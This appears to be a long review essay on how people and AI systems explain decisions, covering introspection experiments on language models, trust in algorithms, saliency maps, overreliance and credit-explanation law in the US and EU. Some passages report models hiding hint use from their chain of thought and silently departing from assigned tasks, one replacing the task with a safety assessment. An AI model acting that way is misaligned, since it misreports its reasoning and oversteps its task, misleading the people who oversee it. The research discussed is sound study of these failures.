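Hints are part of the text a model reads. It is harder to establish whether a model can report anything about the activity inside its own network. Young mentions Kadavath and colleagues' finding that language models can predict whether they will answer a question correctly. That is some evidence of self-knowledge, but a model could do this by judging how hard the question looks, as an outsider would.

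In 2025 researchers at Anthropic ran experiments designed to exclude this kind of guess. They recorded the pattern of activity that a concept produces in a model, added it to the model's activity during an unrelated conversation, and asked the model whether it detected an injected thought. Nothing in the text revealed the concept. Claude Opus 4.1 detected and named the concept only about 20% of the time, even at the most favourable settings. The model tended to miss weaker injections, while stronger ones could make its output incoherent.

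When the researchers injected nothing, the model almost never claimed to detect anything. They also asked unrelated questions whose correct answer was no, to check whether an injection just made the model more likely to say yes. These controls make the successes hard to dismiss as luck, but the model missed about four injections in five, so its self-reports are of little use to someone who needs to know why it made a particular decision.

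Another Anthropic experiment resembles the one with swapped photographs. The researchers inserted an out-of-place word into a model's reply and asked whether the model had meant to write it. The model usually described the word as an accident. If the researchers also injected the word's concept into the model's earlier activity, the model more often accepted the word as its own and gave a reason for it. So the model's answer depended partly on its earlier internal state, and not only on whether the word fitted the conversation. But the researchers could also manipulate that state to produce a false explanation.

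In 2025, Plunkett, Morris and colleagues used a method similar to the one in Morris's study of rented homes. They trained GPT-4o and a smaller version of it to choose between options, such as apartments or loans, according to randomly generated weights. The training examples contained choices but did not state the weights. When the researchers later asked for the weights, the models' reports matched the real ones much better than chance, though with considerable error. Further training made the reports more accurate, even for kinds of decisions it had not covered.

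The weights were random, so the models could not have reported them accurately from general knowledge about what people want in an apartment. They might still have inferred the weights indirectly, for example by predicting what they would choose in various cases and working backward. Morris and colleagues could check for this kind of inference by comparing deciders with observers who had seen the same choices, but a model may be able to generate new examples of its own choices internally, which observers would not see. How the model arrived at its report doesn't matter to a user who only wants the report to be accurate.

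### Similar failures with different causes

People and models both leave out influences that would sound odd as reasons and offer ones that sound sensible. A shopper explains a choice by citing quality, and Haiku explains a sum by describing the method taught in schools. Nisbett and Wilson attribute such reports to people's shared theories about what causes what, which a language model could easily learn from human text. Listeners hold these theories too, so they find false explanations from both people and models plausible and have trouble detecting them.

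Training can also lead models to leave influences out of their stated reasoning. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) describes a model that practised arithmetic with hints, 75% of which were correct, so it could score about 75% just by following them. Because training rewarded correct answers but not disclosure, the model followed wrong hints more and more often, while its chain of thought still rarely mentioned hints. Four changes to the training method substantially raised the rate at which it mentioned them, but people such as radiologists cannot be retrained in this way.

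Even two language models can fail in the same way for different reasons. *Emergent Unfaithfulness* (2026) examines models that silently departed from an assigned task. GPT-4o's written reasoning mostly discussed the structure of the documents and never revealed the departure. Claude Sonnet's replaced the task with a safety assessment, which would look responsible to anyone who had not seen the original instruction. The researchers classified these failures from the models' written reasoning, so the real causes may be different. Still, a reader who had learned to recognise one model's evasions could miss the other's, and her knowledge of people's evasions may be no more help.

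The philosopher Uwe Peters argues that people tend to adjust their later behavior to fit the reasons they have given, so a person's stated reasons may also matter after the decision. Whether a model does the same is a separate question from whether its explanation was accurate.

Oh (2024), in *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability*, draws a more favourable conclusion from the unreliability of human explanations. Experts often reconstruct their reasoning after a decision, and studies have found that what they attend to often differs from what they say they considered. People trust them anyway because their judgements have proved reliable. Oh argues that scientists can accept approximate, after-the-fact explanations of their models on similar grounds, provided that they test those explanations against evidence. The argument explicitly excludes generative models, which include language models.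 It also relies on a record of testing, and a radiologist's record of correct diagnoses is evidence that her diagnoses are reliable but not that her explanations of them are.

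## What people assume about machine reasoning, and what explanations change

Judges and radiologists often don't explain how they reached a decision, and few people seem to mind. According to the argument from similarity, this is because people can put themselves in the decider's place and work out the reasoning. Psychologists have tested this by asking people how well they understand human and automated decisions. Others have asked people to predict what a machine will do, with and without an explanation. If people already make assumptions about how a machine reasons, an explanation is useful only if it corrects the wrong ones.

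### The feeling of understanding

In *The Human Black-Box*, Bonezzi, Ostinelli and Melzner (2022) asked about 1,200 people to rate, from 1 to 7, how well they understood a decision-maker. The decision-maker was either a human or an algorithm doing the same job: a judge estimating whether a prisoner would reoffend if released on parole, a recruiter assessing video interviews, or a radiologist diagnosing joint disease from MRI scans. Half gave their rating straight away, and the other half first had to explain in detail how the decision-maker worked, writing "GAP" wherever they didn't know something.

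| Decision | Human | Algorithm | Human, after explaining | Algorithm, after explaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parole | 5.35 | 3.96 | 3.22 | 3.03 |
| Job interviews | 5.92 | 4.15 | 3.74 | 2.94 |
| MRI scans | 4.69 | 3.17 | 2.94 | 2.61 |

People who hadn't tried to explain anything felt that they understood the judge much better than the algorithm. Among those who had tried, the difference almost disappeared, mainly because they rated their understanding of the judge more than two points lower. Psychologists call this overestimation the illusion of explanatory depth, and people show it with mechanical devices and public policies too, until they are asked for the details. For recruiters, a gap of 0.8 remained after the explanations, so part of that difference may have been real.

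These ratings measure confidence rather than knowledge, and Bonezzi and colleagues didn't test whether people explained judges more accurately than algorithms. Someone might know that judges look at past convictions and still give herself a 3 after failing to say how much those convictions count. The method also has a problem, because *Broad effects of shallow understanding* found that explaining something unrelated exposes the illusion too. A difficult writing task may therefore lower people's confidence in general, and may lower high ratings more than low ones. That could bring the ratings for the judge and the algorithm closer together, but it wouldn't explain why they started so far apart.

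In *Understanding, explaining, and utilizing medical artificial intelligence*, Cadario, Longoni and Morewedge (2021) found the same illusion about doctors. In five experiments with 2,699 participants, people overestimated how well they understood medical decisions made by humans. They were more reluctant to use algorithms because they believed they understood doctors better. *The effect of subjective understanding on patients' trust in AI* suggests that patients trust automated preparation of intravenous drugs less for a similar reason.

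Cadario and colleagues reduced the reluctance by briefly explaining how the algorithm worked. They also tested this outside the laboratory, with Google advertisements for an app that checks moles for skin cancer. One version added that the algorithm compares a mole's shape, size and colour with those of cancerous moles. People clicked on that version about 6.4% of the times it appeared, compared with 3.3% for the version without the explanation.

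The result is a little worrying, even though clicking isn't the same as deciding to rely on the app. An advertiser could have used the same words for the skin cancer classifier that mistook surgical ink for a sign of melanoma, and readers would have felt that they understood it without knowing about the ink. In *Unintended effects of algorithmic transparency*, Ostinelli, Bonezzi and Lisjak found that just believing an explanation was available made people feel that they understood an algorithm, and that this feeling could lead them to rely on it without good reason.

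### Why human decisions seem easier to understand

Bonezzi and colleagues think people feel they understand a judge because they imagine making the decision themselves. They tested this by changing how well people thought they could predict whether a prisoner would reoffend. They told half of 400 participants that ordinary people are good at it, and the other half that they are very bad at it. Participants then rated how well they understood how they would make the prediction themselves, and afterwards how a judge or an algorithm would make it.

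The good news raised people's understanding of their own method from 3.98 to 4.53 and of the judge from 3.76 to 4.64, but made no difference to their understanding of the algorithm (3.99 and 3.96). People's ratings of themselves correlated at 0.760 with their ratings of the judge, but at only 0.478 with their ratings of the algorithm.

This fits projection but doesn't prove it. A judge is a person, so anyone who hears that people find the task easy might conclude that the judge's method is simple, without imagining anything. The correlation for the algorithm is also well above zero. Some of that may come from people who rate everything highly, but people may also project onto algorithms to some extent.

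Another experiment changed how similar participants felt to the decision-maker. Some of them wrote about how they fundamentally differed from a radiologist, and they rated their understanding of how radiologists read MRI scans at 3.25 on average, compared with 4.17 for people who hadn't done the exercise. Writing about their differences from an algorithm had no significant effect on how well people thought they understood the algorithm. The exercise taught them nothing about radiology, so a patient's confidence that she could reconstruct a radiologist's reasons may depend on little more than a feeling of similarity. And if people often misjudge the reasons for their own choices, as Nisbett and Wilson argued, she could be wrong even about a radiologist who closely resembled her.

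The feeling of understanding also seems to affect trust, but it explains only part of the difference between trust in people and trust in algorithms. *Supplemental Materials for The Human Black-Box* describes an experiment in which 300 people imagined failing a video interview. They rated their trust in the decision at 4.05 if a recruiter had made it and 2.88 if an algorithm had. Differences in felt understanding accounted statistically for 0.44 of the 1.17-point gap, or a bit more than a third. The rest must have other causes, perhaps including doubts about the algorithm's accuracy or the wish to have someone accountable. Even the third is uncertain, because people who already trust a decision-maker may be more willing to say they understand it.

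In three further experiments, people said whether the decision-maker should have to explain which information it used and how much each piece counted. On a scale from 1 to 7, the average demand was:

| Decision | Human | Algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Prison sentence | 5.17 | 5.79 |
| Job interview | 4.73 | 5.66 |
| Medical scan | 5.43 | 5.77 |

People ask for more explanation from algorithms than from human decision-makers, though this doesn't show that they should. They still ask for a good deal from humans, and the gap is smallest for medical scans. Judging by the averages, people don't seem content to let a radiologist give no reasons.

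Projection can also reduce trust in the human. Bonezzi and colleagues point out that someone inclined to prefer applicants of her own sex might expect a recruiter to do the same, and so trust an algorithm more.

### A theory of how people read a machine's explanation

In the studies described so far, people rated their own understanding. In *A Psychological Theory of Explainability*, Yang, Folke and Shafto (2022) instead asked people to predict a machine's answers, and expressed the idea of projection mathematically. Their theory concerns saliency maps, which highlight the parts of a picture that most influenced a network's answer.

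According to the theory, a person first assumes that the network will label a picture as she would. When she sees the map, she compares it with the maps that she would have drawn to justify each possible label. The closer the network's map is to the one she would have drawn for a label, the more she thinks that the network chose that label. This is Bayes' rule again:

P(c | e, x) ∝ p(e | c, x) × P(c | x)

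Here x is the picture, c is a label and e is the map. The last term is the *prior*, which is how likely she thought the label was before seeing the map. The term before it is the *likelihood*, which measures how well the map fits the label:

p(e | c, x) = λ × exp(−λ × (1 − similarity))

The similarity is 0 if the network's map and her own highlight entirely different regions, and 1 if they highlight the same regions to the same degree. If the network's map highlights two equal regions and hers only one of them, the similarity is 1/√2, or about 0.71. The number λ (lambda) determines how strongly the similarity affects her. The exponential form comes from the psychologist Roger Shepard, who proposed it as a general law of how people generalize from one thing to similar things.

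Suppose a photograph shows a fox asleep on a doormat, and she has to guess whether the network answered "fox" or "doormat". Without a map, she thinks "fox" is 73% likely. Then she sees that the network's map highlights mostly the bristles around the animal. Its similarity to what she would have marked for "fox" is 0.3, and to what she would have marked for "doormat" 0.7. If λ is 5, the calculation is as follows (the λ at the front cancels out):

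- fox: 0.73 × exp(−5 × 0.7) = 0.73 × 0.030 = 0.022
- doormat: 0.27 × exp(−5 × 0.3) = 0.27 × 0.223 = 0.060

The map raises her probability of "doormat" from 0.27 to 0.060 / (0.022 + 0.060), or about 0.73, which reverses her expectation. If λ were 1, the same map would have raised it only to 0.36.

The same calculation shows how an accurate map can mislead her. The network may have correctly answered "fox" while relying mainly on the background, as some networks do. The map would again highlight the doormat, and she would wrongly conclude that the network had made a mistake.

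To test the theory, Yang and colleagues used 89 photographs, of which a ResNet-50 network had labelled 59 wrongly and 30 correctly. For each one, participants guessed which of two labels the network had chosen. One was the true label, and the other was the network's answer if it had made a mistake, or a label it often confused with the true one if it hadn't. Forty-one participants saw only the photographs, and another 46 also saw the saliency maps. To get human maps for comparison, the researchers had other people draw the regions they thought important for each label.

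The paper's statistical estimates imply that participants guessed the network's answer correctly at these rates:

| | Without a map | With a map |
|---|---|---|
| Network was wrong | 33% | 47% |
| Network was right | 86% | 83% |

The maps helped people anticipate the network's mistakes, but even with a map they did so just under half the time, which is worse than random guessing. On the 30 photographs the network got right, the maps made people's guesses slightly worse, though with so few photographs the difference could be due to chance.

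If the loss is real, it could matter a lot, because networks in use are usually right far more often than this one was. The maps improved people's guesses by 14 percentage points when the network erred and worsened them by 3 when it didn't. On these figures, the maps would make guesses worse on average if the network erred on fewer than about 18% of pictures. A hospital might still want the maps, since failing to notice that a network has missed a cancer does much more harm than briefly doubting a correct result.

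The theory's predictions had a correlation of 0.86 with the guesses of people who saw the maps. Some of that accuracy comes from the theory's priors, which were based on the other group's answers to the same photographs. But the comparison between maps also improves the predictions, since a version that used only the priors did significantly worse than the full theory.

### Projection or an expectation of accuracy

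Without maps, participants guessed 73% of the time that the network had chosen the true label. Yang and colleagues take this as evidence that people project their own judgement onto the network. But in summarising their results, they say that participants expected the AI "to mostly be correct". That is a different claim, because I can expect a calculator to get 2 + 2 right without supposing that it adds as I do.

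 Someone who expects a machine to be accurate has no need to think about how it works.

With easy pictures the two ideas are hard to tell apart, because the label a person would choose is nearly always the true one. Participants expected the true label for 86% of the photographs that the network got right, but for only 67% of those that it got wrong, so their expectations depended on the picture. This doesn't fit the simplest version of the rival idea, that people expect the network to be right about three times in four whatever the picture. Perhaps people expect a machine to be accurate except on hard pictures. But unless they know something about networks, they will probably judge which pictures are hard for it by which ones they find hard themselves, which is also a form of projection.

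People's responses to the maps are better evidence, because no one could work out what to conclude from a highlighted doormat just by expecting accuracy. But for the wrong labels, people were asked to mark the regions they believed "the robot attended to", not the ones they would have used, so their drawings may reflect ideas about robots as well as their own judgement.

Optical illusions might provide a cleaner test. Suppose participants know that two lines are the same length but look different. Those who expect the network to be accurate should predict that it will classify the lines as equal, while those who assume it sees as they do should predict that it will classify them as unequal.

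The two papers measured different things, which may explain why they seem to disagree about projection. Yang and colleagues propose that people reason about AI as they do about any other agent, while Bonezzi and colleagues find that people project less onto algorithms than onto humans. A person who has to guess a network's answer may fall back on her own judgement because she has no other information, and still feel that she has no idea how the network works. Yang and colleagues also didn't ask anyone to predict another person's labels, so their results can't show whether people project onto machines as strongly as onto humans. The correlation of 0.478 that Bonezzi and colleagues found for algorithms is consistent with a weaker kind of projection. The tasks also differed, since almost anyone can label a photograph but few people have experience of predicting crime.

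An experiment could settle this by asking the same participants to predict a person's answers and a network's, and to rate how well they understand each. If both papers are right, participants will use their own judgement to predict the network's answers as well as the person's, but will feel much surer that they understand the person.

### What one answer suggests about the next

People who use a language model can also learn about it from its earlier answers. *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan, 2024) studies how they do this, and gives the example of two models that answer every arithmetic question correctly. The first can do nothing else. The second can also do multivariable calculus but, oddly, not the single-variable calculus that students learn first. A user who sees the second model succeed may conclude that it is good at mathematics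 in general. If she then gives it equal numbers of all three kinds of question, it will get a third of them wrong. She would have used the first, weaker model only for arithmetic, and it would have made no mistakes.

To find out how people generalise from a language model's answers, Vafa and colleagues asked participants how likely a model was to answer a question correctly, showed them its answer to a different question, and asked whether they had changed their minds. This produced 18,972 examples from 79 types of task. For most pairs of questions chosen at random, people didn't change their minds. When they did, the pattern was regular enough for BERT, a small language model, to predict it fairly well. According to BERT's predictions, people change their minds more often after a wrong answer than after a right one. Seeing a model get an easy question wrong makes them doubt that it can answer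 a hard one, but seeing it get the easy question right does little to change their expectations.

Language models can fail on easy questions after succeeding on hard ones, so a correct answer is a less reliable guide to what else they can do than it would be for a student. People who saw Llama-2 70B keep track of football players who swapped positions became more confident that it would answer an almost identical question correctly, but it got that one wrong. GPT-4's trouble with matrices whose empty cell had moved would have surprised them too.

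Vafa and colleagues then scored eight models on how well people's expectations matched the models' actual performance. For each question, the score depends on b, the probability that people give to a correct answer:

- if the model is right, the score is b
- if the model is wrong, the score is α × (1 − b)

The weight α is 1 if trusting a wrong answer is as bad as rejecting a right one, and 99 for a user who wants to be 99% sure before relying on the model. The researchers divided the total by the highest possible score, so a perfect match would score 1.

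| Model | α = 1 | α = 99 |
|---|---|---|
| Alpaca (7B) | 0.466 | 0.392 |
| Llama-2 (70B) | 0.512 | 0.381 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.528 | 0.382 |
| GPT-4 | 0.569 | 0.379 |

GPT-4 scored best of the eight models when the two kinds of error counted equally, and worst when wrong answers counted very heavily. Vafa and colleagues conclude that larger models can give people false confidence. This seems plausible, since people have little reason to doubt a model that usually answers correctly.

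But the evidence for this reversal is weaker than it appears. The scores in the last column differ by only 0.013, come from 500 sampled pairs of questions, and are reported without a margin of error. They also use BERT's estimates of what people believe, not the beliefs of people who had tried these models. When α is 99, the score depends almost entirely on how much people doubted the answers that turned out to be wrong. Because the researchers divided by the highest possible score, the result barely rewards GPT-4 for making fewer mistakes. A cautious user might therefore still be better off with GPT-4 than with Alpaca. The models also date from 2023 or earlier, and people's expectations have probably changed since then.

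### Text that makes an answer sound right

Language models usually give reasons with their answers, and these reasons could in principle warn a user that an answer is wrong. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) tested whether they do by showing people a question, a model's answer and its reasons, and asking how likely the answer was to be correct. The 301 participants across the experiments saw answers from GPT-3.5, PaLM2 or GPT-4o.

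The researchers compared people's confidence with the model's own, calculated from the probabilities it assigned to possible answers. When one right answer and one wrong answer were picked at random, the models assigned more confidence to the right one about 75% to 78% of the time. People did so only 59% to 60% of the time, when guessing would have given 50%. So the models' probabilities contained useful information about which answers to trust, but the text conveyed very little of it.

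On the multiple-choice questions, people also overestimated the models' accuracy. The experiment may exaggerate this tendency, because Steyvers and colleagues deliberately included many questions on which the models were unsure. As a result, the models were right only 50% to 63% of the time, and someone used to a model that is usually right would expect higher accuracy.

In a second experiment, the researchers varied the length of the explanations and how sure the model sounded. GPT-3.5's long explanations had a median of 115 words and its short ones 34, and some answers came with only a statement such as "I am sure that the answer is [A]." Longer explanations made people more confident, but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Across the three models, the rate at which people did this was 54% with long explanations and 57% with only the statement of confidence, a difference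 probably due to chance.

The model had already chosen its multiple-choice answers when the researchers asked it for reasons, so the reasons it gave were justifications rather than explanations. It would have given reasons for a wrong answer as readily as for a right one. This may be why these texts had a different effect from the saliency maps. A map can show that a network relied on a doormat, whereas a model asked to defend "doormat" will probably write something about doormats that sounds reasonable. The comparison is only suggestive, because the tasks also differed in other ways. For example, anyone can see that a fox isn't a doormat, but most participants in the language-model experiments knew little about the subjects of the questions.

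Changing how sure the model sounded was more useful. People were less confident when the text began "I am not sure". Steyvers and colleagues then looked only at the cases in which the wording happened to match the model's internal confidence. In those cases, people's confidence was closer to the model's accuracy, and they were better at telling right answers from wrong ones. The researchers selected these cases afterwards, so nobody used a model that adjusted its wording to its confidence.

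Even then, people's own answers to the multiple-choice questions didn't improve. They chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different one, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of the same questions. They had become better at doubting the model but didn't know enough to find the right answer. The same warning might help a doctor more, because she can order another test when she doubts a diagnosis.

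### Whether explanations reduce overreliance

Overreliance means accepting a machine's output when it is wrong. *Show me the evidence* (2026) gives the example of a doctor who accepts an AI diagnosis without checking whether it fits the patient's symptoms. Underreliance means rejecting output that is right. Experimenters have to measure both, because an explanation that makes people trust a system more will reduce underreliance but increase overreliance.

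*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) separates how often people accept answers from how often they judge them correctly. Each participant sees eight answers, four right and four wrong. Without an explanation, a participant might accept three right answers and two wrong ones, and so judge five of the eight correctly. With an explanation, she might accept all four right answers but also three wrong ones, and still judge only five correctly. A company that counted only acceptances would see them rise from five to seven and think the explanation had helped.

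According to *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026), controlled studies have found that explanations can make people rely more on an AI system without improving the decisions they make with it. *Framing an AI with Values Reduces AI Reliance in AI-supported Writing Tasks* (2026) concludes from earlier studies that explanations alone don't reduce overreliance, and can increase it by making people trust the system more. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) reports that even incorrect explanations often make a system seem more reliable.

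The type of explanation makes some difference. In the experiment described in *Engaging with AI* (2025), people found detailed reasoning helpful, but it didn't immediately change how much they relied on the system. Visual explanations had no statistically significant effect. Showing how confident the system was helped people follow it more when it was right and less when it was wrong. This agrees with what Steyvers and colleagues found about uncertain wording, and it suggests that users may benefit more from a reliable statement of uncertainty than from a long explanation.

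Some explanations do help people notice errors. *AI Knows Best?* (2025) cites a study in which causal explanations helped people recognise that a system was unreliable when it was wrong. It also reports that people are more likely to question a decision if its visual and written explanations conflict. But if the decision is right and only the explanation is flawed, most people try to make sense of the explanation instead of doubting the decision. They would probably have done the same with Claude 3.5 Haiku's account of carrying the 1, since the sum was correct.

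Most of these results make sense if explanations help only when people can and do check them against something. Access to sources may help people identify wrong answers, but *Signals, Evidence, and Context* notes that citations can also increase trust when the sources hardly support the claim, which people can find out only by opening them. This effect of merely seeing a citation resembles Ostinelli and colleagues' finding that people feel they understand an algorithm if they think an explanation is available.

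A baker whose bank refuses her a loan is in a fairly good position to check some explanations. If the bank tells her that two missed payments lowered her score, she can look at her statements. A paragraph about the importance of responsible lending would give her little to check.

Experimenters have also tried to make people check a system's answers. One method, called cognitive forcing, requires people to decide for themselves before they see the system's answer, or delays the answer. This may reduce overreliance, but it takes more effort. A radiologist with hundreds of mammograms to read might not accept it, particularly if the tool is right about nearly all of them.

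Underreliance may call for a different approach. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) proposes giving explanations only when the user's trust is low. The idea is that people who trust a system tend to accept any plausible reason, while people who distrust it will examine the reason more critically and may discover that the system is right. Such explanations might not have helped much in the British breast screening study, though. When the Google tool rightly flagged a woman but marked the wrong place, a faithful explanation would have given the readers another reason to reject a correct result.

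## What the law asks human and automated decision-makers to explain

The law mostly requires explanations so that people can find out whether a decision was wrong and do something about it. A bank may therefore owe an applicant an explanation even if it wouldn't help her predict the bank's next decision. Lawmakers wrote many of these duties before AI existed, with human decision-makers in mind.

Doshi-Velez, Kortz and colleagues examined US legal duties to explain decisions in *Accountability of AI Under the Law* (2017). They argue that a useful explanation lets an observer tell how far a particular input influenced the result. People usually want to know which factors mattered most, whether changing one of them would have changed the decision, or why two similar cases had different outcomes. An explanation can answer any of these questions without describing every step the decision-maker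 took.

### When people have to explain themselves

According to Doshi-Velez and colleagues, society demands an explanation when three conditions are met. First, the decision must affect someone other than the decider. An investor who loses her own money doesn't have to explain her strategy to anyone, but she may have to explain it to a client whose money she loses. Second, knowing about an error must have some value, because explanations take time and effort. A casino has no reason to ask a gambler why she made a winning bet at roulette, since it can't recover the money or learn anything useful for the next spin. Third, there must be some reason to suspect an error, such as a surgeon postponing an operation because of the phase of the moon, or a bank treating two apparently identical applicants differently. Company directors may have to explain even decisions that look proper, because they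 could enrich themselves at the shareholders' expense.

These conditions are matters of degree, so people may demand an explanation on weaker evidence of a mistake if the harm is serious and a court could put it right. Explaining also takes time. A doctor who explained every diagnosis to a colleague might make fewer mistakes, but she would see fewer patients. New doctors therefore have to explain their decisions to senior colleagues, while experienced doctors usually don't. Doshi-Velez and colleagues attribute this to the lower risk of error and the greater value of an experienced doctor's time, without suggesting that her colleagues excuse her because they think as she does.

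Similarity to human reasoning may still matter indirectly, through the third condition. People suspect an error when a decision conflicts with what they expected, and they may base that expectation on how they would have decided. If a machine reasons differently, they may suspect errors where there are none, or miss real ones because the result looks normal. The skin cancer classifier's reliance on surgical ink would have been easy to miss for that reason.

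In American courts, a judge who passes a criminal sentence must explain it so that the defendant can detect and challenge any error. A judge usually needs to give little or no explanation for granting or refusing a hearing. Nobody can compel a jury to say why it believed a witness, even though its verdict may matter as much to the defendant as the sentence does.

People usually justify the jury's silence by arguing that jurors who had to defend their verdict in public might choose a popular verdict over a legally correct one. They also argue that allowing people to challenge a jury's reasoning could weaken confidence in trials and slow down the courts. These justifications differ from the argument from similarity, which might also seem to explain the silence, since jurors are ordinary people whose reasoning a defendant could perhaps reconstruct.

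Sometimes the law requires no explanation of a decision. Under strict liability, a person injured by a badly designed product can win damages without anyone asking how the manufacturer chose the design.

### What differs between a person and a program

Doshi-Velez and colleagues distinguish two kinds of factors that determine whether a decision-maker should have to explain a decision. *Extrinsic* factors don't depend on who or what decides. They include the importance of the decision, social norms, and whether an explanation would help anyone act differently in future. For example, being refused a loan harms the applicant equally whether a loan officer or a program made the decision. *Intrinsic* factors depend on the decision-maker, and include how easily it can produce an explanation and how accurate that explanation is likely to be.

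The intrinsic factors favor neither people nor programs overall. A doctor sued by a patient can usually give reasons for her diagnosis, even if she never expected to need them. A program can't do this if it has deleted the information it used, so its designers have to plan for explanations in advance. They also have to choose the human terms the explanation will use, such as "income" or "high blood pressure", and train the system to connect its inputs to them. But a program that keeps exact records can repeat a decision, while a person's later account of her reasons is often unreliable. Doshi-Velez and colleagues add that AI systems don't feel social pressure, so they don't need the protection from it that the law gives juries.

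That last claim looks less secure for language models, which became common after the paper appeared. In the hint tests, models changed their answers because they were told a professor favoured a different one. Fear presumably played no part, but the effect on the answer was much the same as if it had. An exact record may be useful mainly because it allows someone to run the decision again with different inputs.

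Doshi-Velez and colleagues recommend that, for now, AI systems should meet a similar standard to people and be able to explain a decision wherever the law would require a person to. Otherwise, a company could avoid its duties by giving the decision to a machine. Requiring much more could make developers spend money, or accept a less accurate system, to produce explanations that nobody has a legal right to. The recommendation is practical and based on the technology of 2017, and they expect the standards for people and machines may later diverge. It leaves open the moral question of whether the two ought to be treated equally.

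### Changing one input

A *counterfactual explanation* identifies a change in the inputs that would have changed the decision. Suppose x is an application that a program refuses, and x′ is the same application with one detail altered:

f(x) = refused, f(x′) = approved

Nobody needs to know what happens inside a program to test whether a particular factor affected its decision. Doshi-Velez and colleagues give the example of someone who suspects that race improperly affected a loan decision. An investigator can resubmit the application with only the race changed. If the result changes, race made a difference, and they argue that the law needs no further information. The company can keep its formula secret, although it may want to find out whether the training data or the algorithm caused the problem.

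The same method can show the baker what to do next. Suppose the bank's program requires 60 points and gives her 50. Her two missed payments cost her 12 points and her postcode costs her 8:

| Application | Points | Result |
|---|---|---|
| As she submitted it | 50 | Refused |
| Without the missed payments | 62 | Approved |
| With a different postcode | 58 | Refused |

The missed payments made the difference between refusal and approval. The postcode did not, but it still counted against the baker and would have decided the outcome for an otherwise similar applicant with 54 points. If the bank reported only the single changes that would have reversed its decision, it could therefore hide a factor that she has good reason to object to. If the missed payments had also taken off only 8 points, removing either factor alone would not have been enough for approval, although removing both would have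 given her 66 points. The bank could then truthfully say that neither factor was decisive by itself.

Another difficulty is that a program can work out sensitive information from other data. Shopping patterns, for example, can reveal a person's age, gender and social class. If the application has no entry for race, an investigator can't change it, even if the program has reconstructed something close to race from the postcode and other details. Doshi-Velez and colleagues conclude that companies must be able to collect the protected information to test for its influence. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, now allows companies in exceptional cases to process sensitive data where strictly necessary to detect and correct bias, subject to safeguards.

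Unequal treatment is even harder to test for when a system judges images. To find out whether a security system treats men and women differently, an investigator would need two faces that were alike in every respect except gender.

Despite these problems, the method suits machines better than people. An investigator can run a program on two almost identical applications, but a loan officer who has seen the first will remember it when she reads the second. She can say what she thinks she would have done, but this self-report may be wrong. The method also works whether or not the program reasons as she does, because it compares only inputs and outputs.

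### Credit refusals in the United States

In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, require a lender that refuses credit to send an adverse-action notice. The notice must state the main reasons for the refusal or tell the applicant that she can ask for them. The reasons must be ones the lender actually used, and it isn't enough to say that she failed to reach the required score. However, the lender doesn't have to say how or why a factor counted against her.

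The duty depends on what happened to the applicant, so it applies whether a loan officer or a program made the decision. In 2022 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a federal agency, said that having an algorithm too complex to explain doesn't excuse a lender from this duty. The duty comes from the statute and the regulation, so it applies whether or not that guidance remains in force.

### Credit scores before the EU's highest court

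European data protection law distinguishes between decisions made by people and by machines. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The exceptions are decisions that a contract requires, that the law authorises, or to which the person has explicitly consented. When a company uses such a decision, the person can ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved".

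The Court of Justice of the European Union first interpreted Article 22 in 2023, according to Verfassungsblog's *To Score Is to Decide* (2023). In the case, *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), a lender had refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. She asked SCHUFA for the data it held on her. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its methods but, citing trade secrecy, refused to say which factors it had used or how much each counted. It also argued that it only supplied information and that the lenders made the decisions.

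The Court held that calculating a score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court had found that an insufficient score led banks to refuse a consumer's loan application in almost all cases. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, the applicant could have nobody to ask for an explanation. SCHUFA would have no duty to explain a decision it hadn't made, and the bank generally wouldn't know how SCHUFA had calculated the score.

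Involving a bank employee may therefore make no legal difference if she almost always follows the score. The Court did not say how often she would have to depart from it. In the British breast screening study, human readers frequently overruled the AI tool, so it would be hard to argue that the tool alone decided which women to call back.

The judgment also left open how much a company has to reveal. The CJEU took up that question in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), which began when a mobile phone operator refused a woman a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet had found her not creditworthy enough. Dun & Bradstreet told her little more than her score and that it had given certain social and demographic data "equal weighting". An Austrian court ruled in 2019 that this explanation was insufficient, but she had trouble enforcing the ruling.

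An expert appointed by a court in Vienna proposed a demanding list of disclosures. The company would have had to give the woman it had scored the data it used, the mathematical formula, the value it assigned to her for each factor, and the ranges of data that received the same value. It would also have had to list scores it had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check this information.

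The Court of Justice instead required the company to describe the "procedure and principles" so that a person can understand which of her data it used, as MLex's *Individuals must get understandable information on credit-score workings, top EU court says* (2025) reports. A complex formula alone would not be enough. The Court suggested that the company might meet its duty with a counterfactual explanation, telling her how far different personal data would have changed the result. If a company believes that the information includes a trade secret, it must submit the matter to an authority or a court, which weighs both sides' interests. The Court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), describes the purpose as enabling the person to understand and challenge the decision.

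So the GDPR duty depends on the effect of the decision and on whether a machine made it, not on whether the machine reasons like a person. Article 22 would cover a program that reproduced a loan officer's reasoning exactly, but not a loan officer who decided on a whim. The Court connects the stricter rules to the particular risks of automated processing, such as discrimination. The European Commission has proposed changes to the GDPR, but they were still under negotiation when the AI Omnibus took effect, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*.

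### The right to an explanation in the AI Act

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act also covers decisions in which a human takes part. According to the text on the European Commission's *Article 86* page, it applies when an organisation bases a decision on output from certain high-risk AI systems. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that the affected person considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. She can then ask the organisation for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. Article 86 applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide a right to an explanation, so someone refused by a fully automated system would normally rely on the GDPR.

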